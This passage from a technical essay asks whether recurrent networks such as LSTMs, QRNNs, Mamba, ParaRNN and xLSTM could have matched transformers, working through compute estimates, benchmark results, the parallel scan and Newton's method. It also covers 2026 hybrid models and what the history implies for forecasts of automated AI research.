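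Recurrent models had therefore passed 100 million weights before the transformer existed. Most of the billion weights in Jozefowicz's LSTM belong to a table that turns its state into probabilities for some 800,000 words, but the two recurrent layers alone have 151 million. Perplexity on the benchmark fell from 54.1 for an LSTM with 512 units to 43.7 with 2,048 units and 30.6 with two layers of 8,192 units each. The recurrent layers of these three models have about 2.4, 9.4 and 151 million weights. The first fourfold increase in weights lowered the loss by 0.21, and the sixteenfold increase that followed lowered it by about 0.36, or 0.18 per fourfold increase. Scaling laws predict this kind of slight slowdown, and there is no sign of a plateau.

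The compute for the largest of these LSTMs is also revealing. Shazeer and colleagues reported that ten passes through the data took 59 hours on 32 GPUs, each of which did 1.09 trillion operations per second. The full training took a hundred passes:

590 × 3,600 seconds × 32 × 1.09 × 10¹² ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹

OpenAI's estimate of GPT-1's training compute comes to 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Google had trained an LSTM with nearly that much compute two years earlier, and it set a record. Yudkowsky's guess that the older designs would break down at this scale looks wrong, at least if "scale" means compute.

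The Nvidia run is a similar case. It made three passes through 40 billion characters, which at six operations per weight per character comes to about 6.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. To finish in four hours, each V100 must have averaged 34 trillion operations per second, or 27 percent of its peak. This is close to the 30 percent that Ivanov and colleagues cite for an optimised transformer program. OpenAI had earlier trained the same network on four GPUs, where a single pass took a month.

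Conditions were unusually good for a recurrent network. The mLSTM fitted on a single GPU, so each of the 128 GPUs could hold a full copy and work on different texts. Puri and colleagues used batches of about 32,000 short pieces of text, which gave each GPU about 256 rows, well above the 140 or so that a V100 needs. But the large batches made training delicate. The usual rule of raising the learning rate with the batch size gave much worse results or failed outright, so the team had to find its own schedule. With a model a thousand times larger and texts of thousands of tokens, each GPU would have had too little memory and too few rows.

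The two Google systems suggest how engineers would have continued without the transformer. The GNMT team found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Residual connections let them use eight in each half of the system. They also spread the layers over eight GPUs so that different layers could run at the same time. As a compromise, only the bottom layer read the sentence in both directions, because a layer that reads backwards has to wait for the end of the sentence and would have held up the layers above it.

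Shazeer and colleagues went further and moved most of the weights out of the recurrence. They placed their experts between the LSTM layers, where a chip could apply them to all positions in the text at once, and noted that experts inside the recurrence would lose this benefit. After ten passes through the Billion Word data, their model reached a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 34.7 for the earlier LSTM. On a larger news collection they went up to 137 billion weights, though quality stopped improving at about half that. This is some of the best evidence for the fourth position, because it shows that one of the transformer's inventors was already enlarging recurrent models with layers that work in parallel across the text before the transformer appeared.

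### GPT-1 with an LSTM inside

The method behind GPT-1 did not depend on the transformer either. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on about 7,000 unpublished books and fine-tuned it for particular tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. ELMo had already used pretrained LSTMs to set records on six language tasks. Radford's team repeated the GPT-1 procedure with an LSTM to isolate the effect of the architecture.

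| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | 74.7 |
| Pretrained LSTM | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 |

The transformer did better than the LSTM on all but one task. But using the LSTM instead lowered the average score by only 5.6 points, whereas leaving out pretraining lowered it by 14.8. Without transformers, OpenAI would still have had good reason to pretrain larger models.

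It is hard to tell how much of the 5.6 points is due to the architecture. The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units. If its inputs were as wide as the transformer's, that layer had about 23 million weights, compared with 85 million in the transformer's twelve layers. A larger LSTM might have narrowed the gap or been harder to train. The researchers also reported that the LSTM's performance varied more when they tested it on tasks without fine-tuning, and they took this as a sign that the transformer's structure helps with transfer.

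This evidence refutes the claim that recurrent networks had stalled at 100 million weights, but it doesn't show that they would have kept up. The largest single recurrent models took around 10²⁰ operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3,000 times as many. There are almost no recorded results for ordinary LSTMs in that range, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the transformer's gains are largest.

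### Shuffled sentences and whole articles

The best published scores on the Billion Word Benchmark show no break in the trend when the transformer arrived. The best perplexity was 51.3 at the end of 2013, 30.0 for a single model in early 2016, and 28.0 with Shazeer's mixture-of-experts model a year later. In September 2018, Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli at Facebook reached 23.0 with a transformer. Loss fell by about 0.25 a year up to early 2016 and by about 0.1 a year after that, so progress on this test was slower after the transformer arrived than in the best years of the LSTM.

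Results on WikiText-103, a test made of Wikipedia articles, suggest the opposite. LSTMs with extra memory for recent words reached a perplexity of 40.8 in late 2016 and 29.2 in March 2018. Six months later, the same paper by Baevski and Auli reported 18.7. The loss fell by 0.33 in the first fifteen months and by 0.45 in the next six. Some of the second drop came from their model's better way of representing rare words, but the drop is much too large to look like a continuation of the trend.

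The two tests differ mainly in how much context they offer. The sentences in the Billion Word Benchmark are in random order, so nothing outside the current sentence helps to predict the next word, and an LSTM can usually retain one sentence. In articles, a model can predict better if it can use text from many paragraphs back. The fourth position is therefore about right for short texts and much weaker for long ones, which the field has moved steadily towards since 2018.

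### Compute and the automation of research

The dispute matters for forecasts because a late discovery can cause a larger jump than an early one. If laboratories have far more compute than their methods can use, a better method can use the surplus all at once. Branwen warned that each further year without the transformer would have added to such a surplus. Christiano accepted the logic but thought the transformer was a poor example of it. He would expect a sudden takeoff if laboratories had 10³⁰ operations available but were using methods that stop improving at 10²⁵. Language modelling seems to have had no surplus like this in 2017, because the largest LSTMs had already used about as much compute as anyone was then spending on a language model.

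A more recent worry is that AI systems could take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly without new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Their models rely on a number r, the returns to research. When the total research effort so far doubles, software becomes 2ʳ times as efficient. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software also means more research. With R for the total effort, research then proceeds at a rate proportional to Rʳ, and the time needed to double R is proportional to

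R / Rʳ = R^(1 − r)

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. With r = 0.75, each doubling takes 19 percent more time than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

Estimates of r are based on a period when software improved and training runs grew at the same time. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's commentary on the LSTM experiments, points out that this could greatly inflate them. If much of the measured progress came from using a few scale-dependent ideas, chiefly the transformer, in ever larger runs, then gains attributed to researchers in the forecasts actually came from compute. An automated researcher with a fixed amount of compute would not get those gains. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), if progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, r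 is half as large, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

Ho also makes a correction that raises r. Many estimates of r assume that software becomes three times as efficient every year. He now thinks ten times is closer, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. This should roughly double r, because r is a ratio of growth rates and log 10 is about 2.1 times log 3. The two corrections would then nearly cancel, though both numbers are little more than informed guesses. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but still possible. He gives about a 15 percent chance of an acceleration on the order of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

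Josephson puts more weight on how researchers find such ideas. He argues that the most important advances bring little or no benefit in small models, so a laboratory without much compute would miss them. In his team's experiments with a model of 165 million weights, three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5. He attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gains to advances that need scale, nearly all of them the transformer and its derivatives. That share depends on his doubtful estimate that the transformer brought a gain of 10 to 50. If he is right, export controls on chips would slow the discovery of new methods as well as the training of large models.

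Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He added that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that "small" means something different now. A test on a few hundred H100s is small for a leading laboratory, but it would have been enormous a few years ago, and most academics still can't run one. He thinks the leading laboratories probably get enough of a signal from these mid-sized experiments.

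The history of the transformer mostly supports Davidson. Vaswani and colleagues needed only one machine to beat every earlier system on German, and Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's steeper slope by comparing very small models of several sizes. So an advantage that grows with scale can still be easy to find at small scale. But a researcher who tested only one size could have wrongly preferred the LSTM, which did better in the speech experiments when both models were small. Small experiments can also make a bad idea look good. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look promising in small models but disappoint in large ones.

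The Chinchilla correction is a better example for Josephson, because DeepMind trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights each, to find it. An automated researcher with little compute could not easily have done the same.

Even when small runs are enough to discover a scale-dependent idea, its full benefit comes only in large runs. Ho's version of the bottleneck therefore holds even if Davidson is right about discovery, which makes it the more robust version. But it assumes that new ideas would resemble the old ones. Ho accepts that very capable AI researchers might find methods with large gains at a fixed scale, but he suspects that these are rare, since people would otherwise have found more of them.

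### Gains since the transformer

If progress is a steady series of improvements, more large steps should have followed after 2017. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looked for them in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and found few. He gives great weight to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. For everything else in the core learning algorithm since 2018, he estimates a combined gain of less than a factor of 10. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture of experts and less than 1.5 to five smaller refinements together, and he allows another factor of 2 for anything he missed.

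Byrnes puts several other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some innovations made long context windows affordable, which he considers important but can't quantify. Engineers also work constantly to keep new chips busy, but utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so this work cannot add up to an exponential trend. Better data is a further category. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches the GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, and training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might divide up:

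6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also stresses that he has never trained a language model. Because he takes much of his evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, his account and theirs do not independently support each other.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment from September 2026. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Because loss is not comparable across different texts, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed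 for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The 3.7-fold gain fits Byrnes's estimate fairly well. Neither GPT-2 nor OLMo-2, the recipes at the two ends of the comparison, uses a mixture of experts, and including his factor of 2 or 3 for that would bring the total to between 7 and 11. The data gain of 12.0 is harder to interpret. Multiplying it by 3.7 gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the whole period. The two kinds of improvement seem to overlap considerably when measured in compute, even though their effects on the test score mostly add up. Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text.

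Their baseline was already a transformer, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. But it does make that switch look exceptional, because no later change to the architecture comes close to the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for it, even in small models. Patel and Han, however, think work on models since 2019 was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory as runs grew. An experiment with a fixed, small budget doesn't capture that benefit, just as it wouldn't capture the benefit of parallel training.

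Whether most of the recent gains came from data also matters for automated research. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could make this kind of progress simply by training on different selections of text and comparing the results. Forethought is more cautious, because better data has so far mostly meant extracting what human experts already know, and AI systems that surpass the experts will have to produce better material themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating.

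Byrnes draws a different conclusion from much the same history. He reasons that if people came close to the best possible training efficiency within a few years of adopting the transformer, they would probably do the same with whatever replaces it. He expects the replacement to need far less compute and not to depend on human training data. In that case, compute would hardly be a bottleneck, and a second break of this kind could lead to superintelligence very suddenly.

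## Whether recurrent networks catch up when trained in parallel

The transformer brought parallel training and self-attention into language modelling together, so its success alone cannot show how much each contributed. Some networks of 2016 and 2017 had most of the transformer's training speed but no self-attention. Researchers have since worked out how to train recurrent networks in parallel. If speed was all that recurrent networks lacked, these newer ones should do as well as transformers.

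### Convolutions instead of self-attention

A convolutional layer can compute all positions at once, but it combines only a small window of neighbouring positions. Six stacked layers, each with a five-position window, cover just 25 positions. ConvS2S, which Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a month before the transformer, stacked layers in this way. ByteNet, which Nal Kalchbrenner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2016, covered a wider span by leaving gaps between the positions it combined and widening the gaps from layer to layer.

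ConvS2S and ByteNet were both fast, but neither translated much better than recurrent networks. In English-to-German translation, ConvS2S scored only about half a BLEU point higher than Google's recurrent GNMT, and ByteNet, at 23.75, scored almost a point lower. ByteNet had a harder task because it worked with single characters and had no attention, while ConvS2S let its decoder attend to the source sentence. Even the base transformer clearly beat both models.

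In language modelling, parallelism brought a clearer benefit. Yann Dauphin and colleagues at Facebook trained a convolutional model on the Billion Word Benchmark for two weeks on 8 GPUs and reached a perplexity of 31.9. Jozefowicz's LSTM had reached 30.6 after three weeks on 32 GPUs, which is six times as much GPU time, ignoring differences between the GPUs. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the convolutional model reached 37.2, well below an ordinary LSTM's 48.7. But less than two years later, a Facebook transformer reached 18.7.

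A later experiment suggests that self-attention does not account for all of that lead, at least for short texts. In 2019 Felix Wu and colleagues replaced the self-attention in a translation transformer with convolutions whose weights depend on the current word, keeping the other layers and the attention to the source sentence. Their model scored 29.7 on the German test, slightly more than the best comparable transformer. ConvS2S therefore probably scored lower than the transformer partly because of its other layers and its training settings.

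### Recurrence without matrices

Other researchers kept the recurrence and made it cheaper. James Bradbury and colleagues at Salesforce did this in 2016 with the quasi-recurrent network, or QRNN, which removes the weight matrices that an LSTM applies to its previous state. A convolution first computes the gates fₜ and the new content zₜ for all positions together. What remains of the recurrence is

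hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ zₜ

The QRNN still took these steps in order, but each step needed only a few operations per component. An LSTM with a state of 1,024 numbers applies 4.2 million recurrent weights at every position, while a QRNN of that size applies none. Bradbury and colleagues found that QRNNs ran up to 16 times as fast as Nvidia's optimised LSTM software, with the largest gains for long texts and small batches. Their QRNNs also did slightly better than LSTMs of the same size at classifying film reviews, modelling a small collection of news text and translating.

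The simple recurrent unit (SRU), which Tao Lei and colleagues introduced in 2017, is similar. In its final version, the gates do depend on the previous state, but each component of a gate depends only on the matching component of that state. The SRU ran five to nine times as fast as the optimised LSTM on classification and question answering, and was more accurate.

Recurrent networks that trained quickly appeared before or shortly after the transformer, but they did not keep up with it. In March 2018 a QRNN reached a perplexity of 33.0 on WikiText-103 after only 12 hours on one GPU. That was impressive for so little computation, but an LSTM with extra memory for recent words did better the same month, and by September the transformer was far ahead of both. The QRNN also did worse than the LSTM on text split into characters, and its developers suspected that the missing recurrent matrices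 were the cause.

No laboratory trained a QRNN or SRU at anything like the scale of GPT-3, so these results don't show how far either could have gone. But they make it unlikely that slow training was the only thing limiting recurrent networks. The SRU worked best when combined with attention. Lei and colleagues raised a transformer's translation scores by an average of 0.7 BLEU by building SRU layers into it. In 2021 Lei added a small amount of attention to an SRU language model, which then did better than leading transformers with a third to a tenth of the training compute.

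### The parallel scan

A QRNN computes its gates from the input alone, which makes its recurrence linear in the state. This allows a further speed-up, because a chip does not have to take linear steps in order. If the state is a single number, each step has the form hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, and two successive steps merge into one step of the same form:

a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The chip can therefore merge steps 3 and 4 before it has computed h₂. An algorithm called the parallel scan organises these merges into rounds.

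Suppose each step halves the old state and then adds a number, and the numbers are 4, 6, 2 and 8. If the state starts at zero, computing the steps in order gives 4, 8, 6 and 11. The scan instead writes each step as a pair (a, b). In the first round, each position merges its pair with the pair one place to the left. In the second round, it merges the result with the result two places to the left.

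| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1/2, 4) | (1/2, 6) | (1/2, 2) | (1/2, 8) |
| After round 1 | (1/2, 4) | (1/4, 8) | (1/4, 5) | (1/4, 9) |
| After round 2 | (1/2, 4) | (1/4, 8) | (1/8, 6) | (1/16, 11) |

Each pair in the last row covers every step from the beginning up to its position. Since the state starts at zero, the second number in the pair is the state at that position. The merges within a round do not depend on one another, so the chip can do them all at once. Each round doubles the number of steps a pair can cover, so n positions need log₂ n rounds. A text of 2,048 tokens takes 11 rounds instead of 2,048 steps. This version of the scan makes about 20,000 merges for such a text, ten times as many as working in order, though other versions need only about twice as many as working in order.

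In September 2017, three months after the transformer paper, Eric Martin and Chris Cundy published GPU software that applied the scan to recurrent networks. It made several linear designs up to nine times faster. Recurrent networks could therefore be trained in parallel almost as soon as the transformer appeared, but years passed before a recurrent language model trained this way became a serious competitor.

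Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, was such a model. It stores 16 numbers for each component of its layers where a QRNN stores one, and the input at each position determines how much of each number the model keeps. During the scan, the software keeps this larger state in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and avoids writing every state to main memory. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights did about as well on common tests as transformers twice its size.

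Classic recurrent networks can be simplified into designs similar to Mamba. In *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), Leo Feng and colleagues removed the previous state from the gates of the LSTM and GRU and dropped the tanh functions. The resulting minLSTM and minGRU have linear updates and trained about 200 times as fast as the originals at 512 tokens. Their losses were close to those of Mamba and a transformer, but the only language test was predicting characters in Shakespeare, which is weak evidence about large models.

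Many newer linear networks replace the scan with a method better suited to the GPU's matrix units. As Mishra and colleagues explain, the software splits the text into chunks. Within each chunk, it compares all pairs of positions by matrix multiplication, much as attention does. It passes only the state from one chunk to the next, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Newton's method for nonlinear networks

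A standard LSTM or GRU applies a nonlinear function between steps, so two steps do not combine into a simpler one. Danieli and colleagues at Apple get around this with Newton's method, which solves nonlinear equations by repeated linear approximation. Others had already tried the method on recurrent networks for time series. The Apple team's software, ParaRNN, extends it to large language models.

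The method treats the states of the whole text as unknowns in a set of equations, hₜ − f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) = 0, with one equation for each position. It starts from a guess, for which every position computes its state as if the previous state were zero. All positions can do this at once. Each then computes rₜ, the amount by which its guess misses the value that f gives, and Jₜ, the rate at which f changes with the previous state. The corrections δₜ to the guesses have to satisfy

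δₜ = Jₜ δₜ₋₁ + rₜ

The corrections follow a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can compute them. The method adds them to the guesses and repeats until the equations hold.

A network with one number as its state and the update hₜ = tanh(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) shows how quickly this can work. For the inputs 1, 0.5, −0.5 and 1, the method gives these values:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
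| First guess | 0.762 | 0.462 | −0.462 | 0.762 |
| After one pass | 0.762 | 0.707 | −0.149 | 0.738 |
| After two passes | 0.762 | 0.707 | −0.146 | 0.729 |
| Step-by-step result | 0.762 | 0.707 | −0.146 | 0.729 |

Each pass makes at least one more position exactly right, so the method never needs more passes than there are positions. If it needed close to that many, computing the states in order would be faster. Danieli and colleagues found that their networks' error fell to the limit of the computer's precision within three or four passes, both before and after training, and that longer texts hardly changed this, so they always use three. For 2,048 tokens, the forward pass then takes 33 rounds of merging. The backward pass needs only one scan of 11 rounds because it is already linear, which brings the total to 44 rounds, compared with 4,096 sequential steps. Three passes may not be enough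 for other types of recurrent network, so researchers have to check each new one.

A more serious difficulty is the size of Jₜ. When the state is a vector, Jₜ is a matrix, and each merge in the scan has to multiply two such matrices. For a state of 4,096 numbers, a single Jₜ has 16.8 million entries. Even at two bytes per entry, a text of 2,048 tokens would need 69 gigabytes in every layer to store these matrices. Danieli and colleagues avoid this by making the recurrent matrices diagonal in their ParaGRU and ParaLSTM. Each component of a gate then depends only on its own component of the previous state, as in the SRU, and Jₜ has only one entry per component in the ParaGRU and four in the ParaLSTM. But each component of the state then runs as a separate small recurrence, and information can pass between components only in the other layers.

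### What ParaRNN achieved

ParaRNN ran up to 665 times as fast as a naive program that computed the same recurrence sequentially. This figure exaggerates the practical gain, because Mishra and colleagues' optimised sequential GRU software comes within a factor of two or three of a transformer's speed. At 7 billion weights, a training step took 18 percent longer with the ParaGRU than with a transformer, and 38 percent longer with the ParaLSTM. Only these ratios are usable, because the published step times and batch sizes imply that the transformer exceeded the peak rate of its H100 chips by about a third.

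Danieli and colleagues trained each design at four sizes on the same web text. The table gives the perplexities.

| Model | 400 million weights | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.00 | 12.90 | 10.97 | 9.55 |
| ParaGRU | 18.56 | 13.20 | 10.92 | 9.19 |
| ParaLSTM | 18.40 | 13.11 | 10.87 | 9.16 |
| Mamba-2 | 16.49 | 12.26 | 10.13 | 8.62 |

The transformer did better than both nonlinear networks at the two smaller sizes and worse than both at the two larger ones. As size increased, the ParaLSTM's loss went from 0.08 above the transformer's to 0.04 below it. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary LSTMs, whose disadvantage grew with scale. Mamba-2, which is linear, did best at every size.

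The 7-billion-weight ParaLSTM had lower perplexity than the transformer, but it scored slightly lower on a test of choosing the right ending for a passage and almost four points lower on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. All four models scored close to random guessing on MMLU.

Most of a ParaLSTM model is not an LSTM, which is one reason for caution. The researchers started with a recent transformer design and replaced only the attention, keeping its feed-forward layers, normalisation and residual connections. They also added a convolution over a few neighbouring tokens and an extra gate, both taken from Mamba. Without them, neither the ParaLSTM nor the ParaGRU could solve even a small test of recalling pairs.

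The texts were also short, at 2,048 tokens. A fixed-size state has much less to retain from them than from the long documents and conversations that current models handle, so the researchers did not test recurrent networks in the conditions where they do worst. They trained models of each size on only one amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight, or 138 billion tokens for the largest models. Training one of those took about a fiftieth of the operations used for GPT-3. Waleffe and colleagues trained their Mamba-2 model on 25 times as many tokens and saw some of its differences from the transformer change during training.

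The transformer may not have been at its best either. Mamba-2's lead over it tripled from the smallest size to the largest, but the two designs scored nearly the same on common tests in Waleffe and colleagues' much longer runs. The results are good evidence that a nonlinear recurrent network with 7 billion weights can be trained at nearly a transformer's speed and reach about the same loss, but a small difference in perplexity between single training runs is weak evidence that recurrence is better.

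### xLSTM and the cost of attention

*xLSTM Scaling Laws*, an October 2025 paper from Linz, Austria, gives the most thorough comparison of losses. Its authors include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM in the 1990s, and some of the team work for NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. The team made 672 training runs, 292 with transformers and 380 with xLSTM. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights, and the largest run took 8.5 × 10²² operations. Together, the runs used about as much compute as training GPT-3.

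At every compute budget in this range, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer. It also kept improving at a steady rate when the researchers trained small models on up to a hundred times the usual amount of text per weight, as companies often do to make models cheaper to run.

The explanation seems to be that an xLSTM layer needs fewer operations to combine information from different positions, so the same compute budget allows a larger model. Among models with the best number of weights for their budget, those of the same size had nearly the same loss regardless of design. With texts of 16,384 tokens, attention took up more of the transformer's budget and the best transformer became noticeably smaller, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size.

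The size of the advantage therefore depends on the set-up. Most runs used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes up much of the computation, especially in small models with short vectors. The transformer was a copy of Llama 2, from 2023, with full attention in every layer. The study measured only loss, which can hide a large weakness in recall.

Despite its name, this xLSTM is rather different from the recurrent networks of 2017. The xLSTM family has two types of layer. The sLSTM keeps a nonlinear recurrence and a vector state. The mLSTM has a linear recurrence and a matrix state, which makes it a relative of Mamba-2. The models in the scaling study use only the mLSTM, so their success shows that a linear recurrent network with a large state can compete with transformers, but leaves open whether a nonlinear one can.

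### Small states or nonlinear updates

Classic recurrent networks usually do worse than linear ones in modern comparisons, and it is natural to blame the nonlinearity. Mishra and colleagues think most of the blame belongs to the small state. Their M²RNN layer, published in March 2026, keeps a nonlinear update but has a matrix H as its state:

Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

As in linear networks, new content enters the matrix as the product of a key and a value. The forget gate fₜ depends only on the input. In the models, each of the many small state matrices has 64 rows and 16 columns, so W needs only 16 × 16 weights.

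The researchers tested their explanation by adding the matrix state and the forget gate separately to a simple recurrent network with about 410 million weights. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| State | Numbers in the state | Without forget gate | With forget gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 1,360 | 33.45 | 26.95 |
| Matrix | 86,016 | 26.41 | 22.97 |

A state 63 times as large lowered perplexity by 7.0 points, and the gate alone lowered it by 6.5. The larger state helped much more than the gate on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. Since the LSTM already had gates, the relevant comparison for it is between the two gated networks. The larger state improved their perplexity from 26.95 to 22.97, even with the nonlinear update. The full M²RNN matched Mamba-2 at this size.

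Training an M²RNN layer remains sequential. Mishra and colleagues doubt that Newton's method would help, because it needs several passes and because diagonal matrices remove much of nonlinear networks' power. The matrix state eases the shortage of rows that makes ordinary recurrent networks inefficient on GPUs. All 64 rows of a state are multiplied by the same W, so even one text gives the GPU's matrix units enough rows. If the separate speed tests of the two models are comparable, M²RNN still trained 2.7 times more slowly than a transformer on texts of 4,096 tokens.

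Their 7-billion-weight models include one closer to the old designs, a GRU with an ordinary vector state, also trained in order. It reached a perplexity of 14.80 on Wikipedia text, slightly better than the transformer's 14.94. At 410 million weights the GRU had been behind, with 25.80 against 23.32. ParaRNN shows the same pattern, but that work came from a different team and used Newton's method. The GRU remained far behind on retrieval, however, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each design separately.

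### What this means for the LSTM of 2017

These experiments strongly suggest that recurrence itself doesn't keep a language model from reaching a transformer's loss. They also weaken the case that recurrent networks inevitably fall further behind as they grow. Gundlach and colleagues measured that trend in single-layer LSTMs without feed-forward layers. When the recurrent layers are part of a modern architecture, the gap seems to shrink with size, at least up to 7 billion weights.

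But nobody has trained the LSTM of 2017 in parallel at this scale. Its gates depend on the whole previous state through full matrices, and every method that made recurrent training parallel in large language models has changed that dependence. Mamba and the mLSTM removed the previous state from the gates, and the ParaLSTM made the matrices diagonal. Even if the LSTM had trained as fast as a transformer in 2017, it would still have had a small state and few of the surrounding components that later models rely on.

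Some of the transformer's lead over GNMT in 2017 came from improvements that a recurrent network could also use. In 2018 Mia Xu Chen and colleagues at Google rebuilt an LSTM translation system with techniques from the transformer, including layer normalisation and several attention heads over the source sentence. The new system, RNMT+, scored slightly higher than the big transformer in both English-to-German and English-to-French translation, although its LSTM layers still processed tokens in order.

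This somewhat supports the view that progress would have continued without the transformer. By the end of 2017, researchers had fast recurrent layers, the parallel scan and a way to place large feed-forward layers between recurrent ones. A laboratory could have combined them and then enlarged the state. But such a network would have been about as new a design as the transformer, and it would also have relied on parallel training. Its success would have shown that language models needed some fast way to train, but not that fast training was all the old LSTM lacked.

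### Hybrid models in 2026

Companies that build large models now use recurrent layers mainly to process long texts with fewer computing resources, since the memory these layers need does not grow with the length of the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the layer designs of their leading models, so the best evidence comes from open models.

The largest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights. *Kimi K3开放日*, the release notes from Moonshot AI (月之暗面), describes three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which, despite its name, is a linear recurrent design based on DeltaNet. The attention layers can draw on the whole text but store their keys and values in compressed form. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reports that Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the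 world at its release on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. A model with mostly recurrent layers can therefore come close to the best available.

*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as essentially a larger version of Kimi Linear, an experimental hybrid model from October 2025. Moonshot AI trained Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion weights, alongside a version that used only attention, using the same recipe for both. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reports that the hybrid did better on every task tested. It also needed up to 75 percent less memory for keys and values, as expected if three quarters of its layers store none, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

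Other companies have chosen similar proportions. The table combines layer counts from 李's *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (2026), an article on how Chinese companies' designs have changed, with model sizes from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. It also adds Kimi K3.

| Model | Released | Weights | Recurrent to attention layers | Share with attention | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
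| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 7 to 1 | 12.5% | full |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 3 to 1 | 25% | full, compressed |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion | 3 to 1 | 25% | sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | by September 2026 | 320 billion | 34 to 11 | 24% | sparse |

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but each query uses only a selection of them. 李 sees a trend in 2026 towards using sparse attention in the layers where hybrids previously used full attention. Hybrids are also spreading among small research models. On 30 November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI released five small hybrids with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, which its *Introducing Olmicro* describes as fully open.

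These models do not yet use nonlinear recurrent layers, but they could include a few without training much more slowly. Mishra and colleagues replaced one recurrent layer in a 40-layer hybrid with an M²RNN layer. Perplexity fell from 13.51 to 13.07, and training slowed by no more than 6 percent because only one layer had to process the text in order.

The experience of the company MiniMax shows why results from small models may not settle whether recurrent networks catch up with transformers. According to 李, the company considered using linear recurrent layers throughout after a model with about 15 billion weights nearly matched a transformer. Larger models then had trouble finding exact details in long texts, so the company restored attention in every eighth layer. It ran about 3,700 training experiments before committing to the full-size MiniMax-01.

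As MiniMax scaled up further, the hybrid fell behind full attention on multi-step reasoning problems. The team found a fix that worked in small models, but its earlier tests had not revealed the weakness, and it could not rule out others. It returned to full attention for its next main model, M2. By 2026 customers were running agents whose working histories kept growing, and full attention again required too much computation. For M3, released in June, MiniMax chose sparse attention instead of recurrence. With a million tokens of context, this cut the computation per token to about a twentieth of the previous model's.

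## What parallel processing gives up

The parallelism that makes a transformer fast to train also limits how much step-by-step computation it can do in one pass over a text. By the thousandth token, an LSTM has updated its state a thousand times, and each update can build on the last. A transformer with 96 layers has only those 96 layers in which to build on earlier results, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer text gives it more work to do in parallel but no more sequential steps.

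### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from the bits it receives. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited processors.

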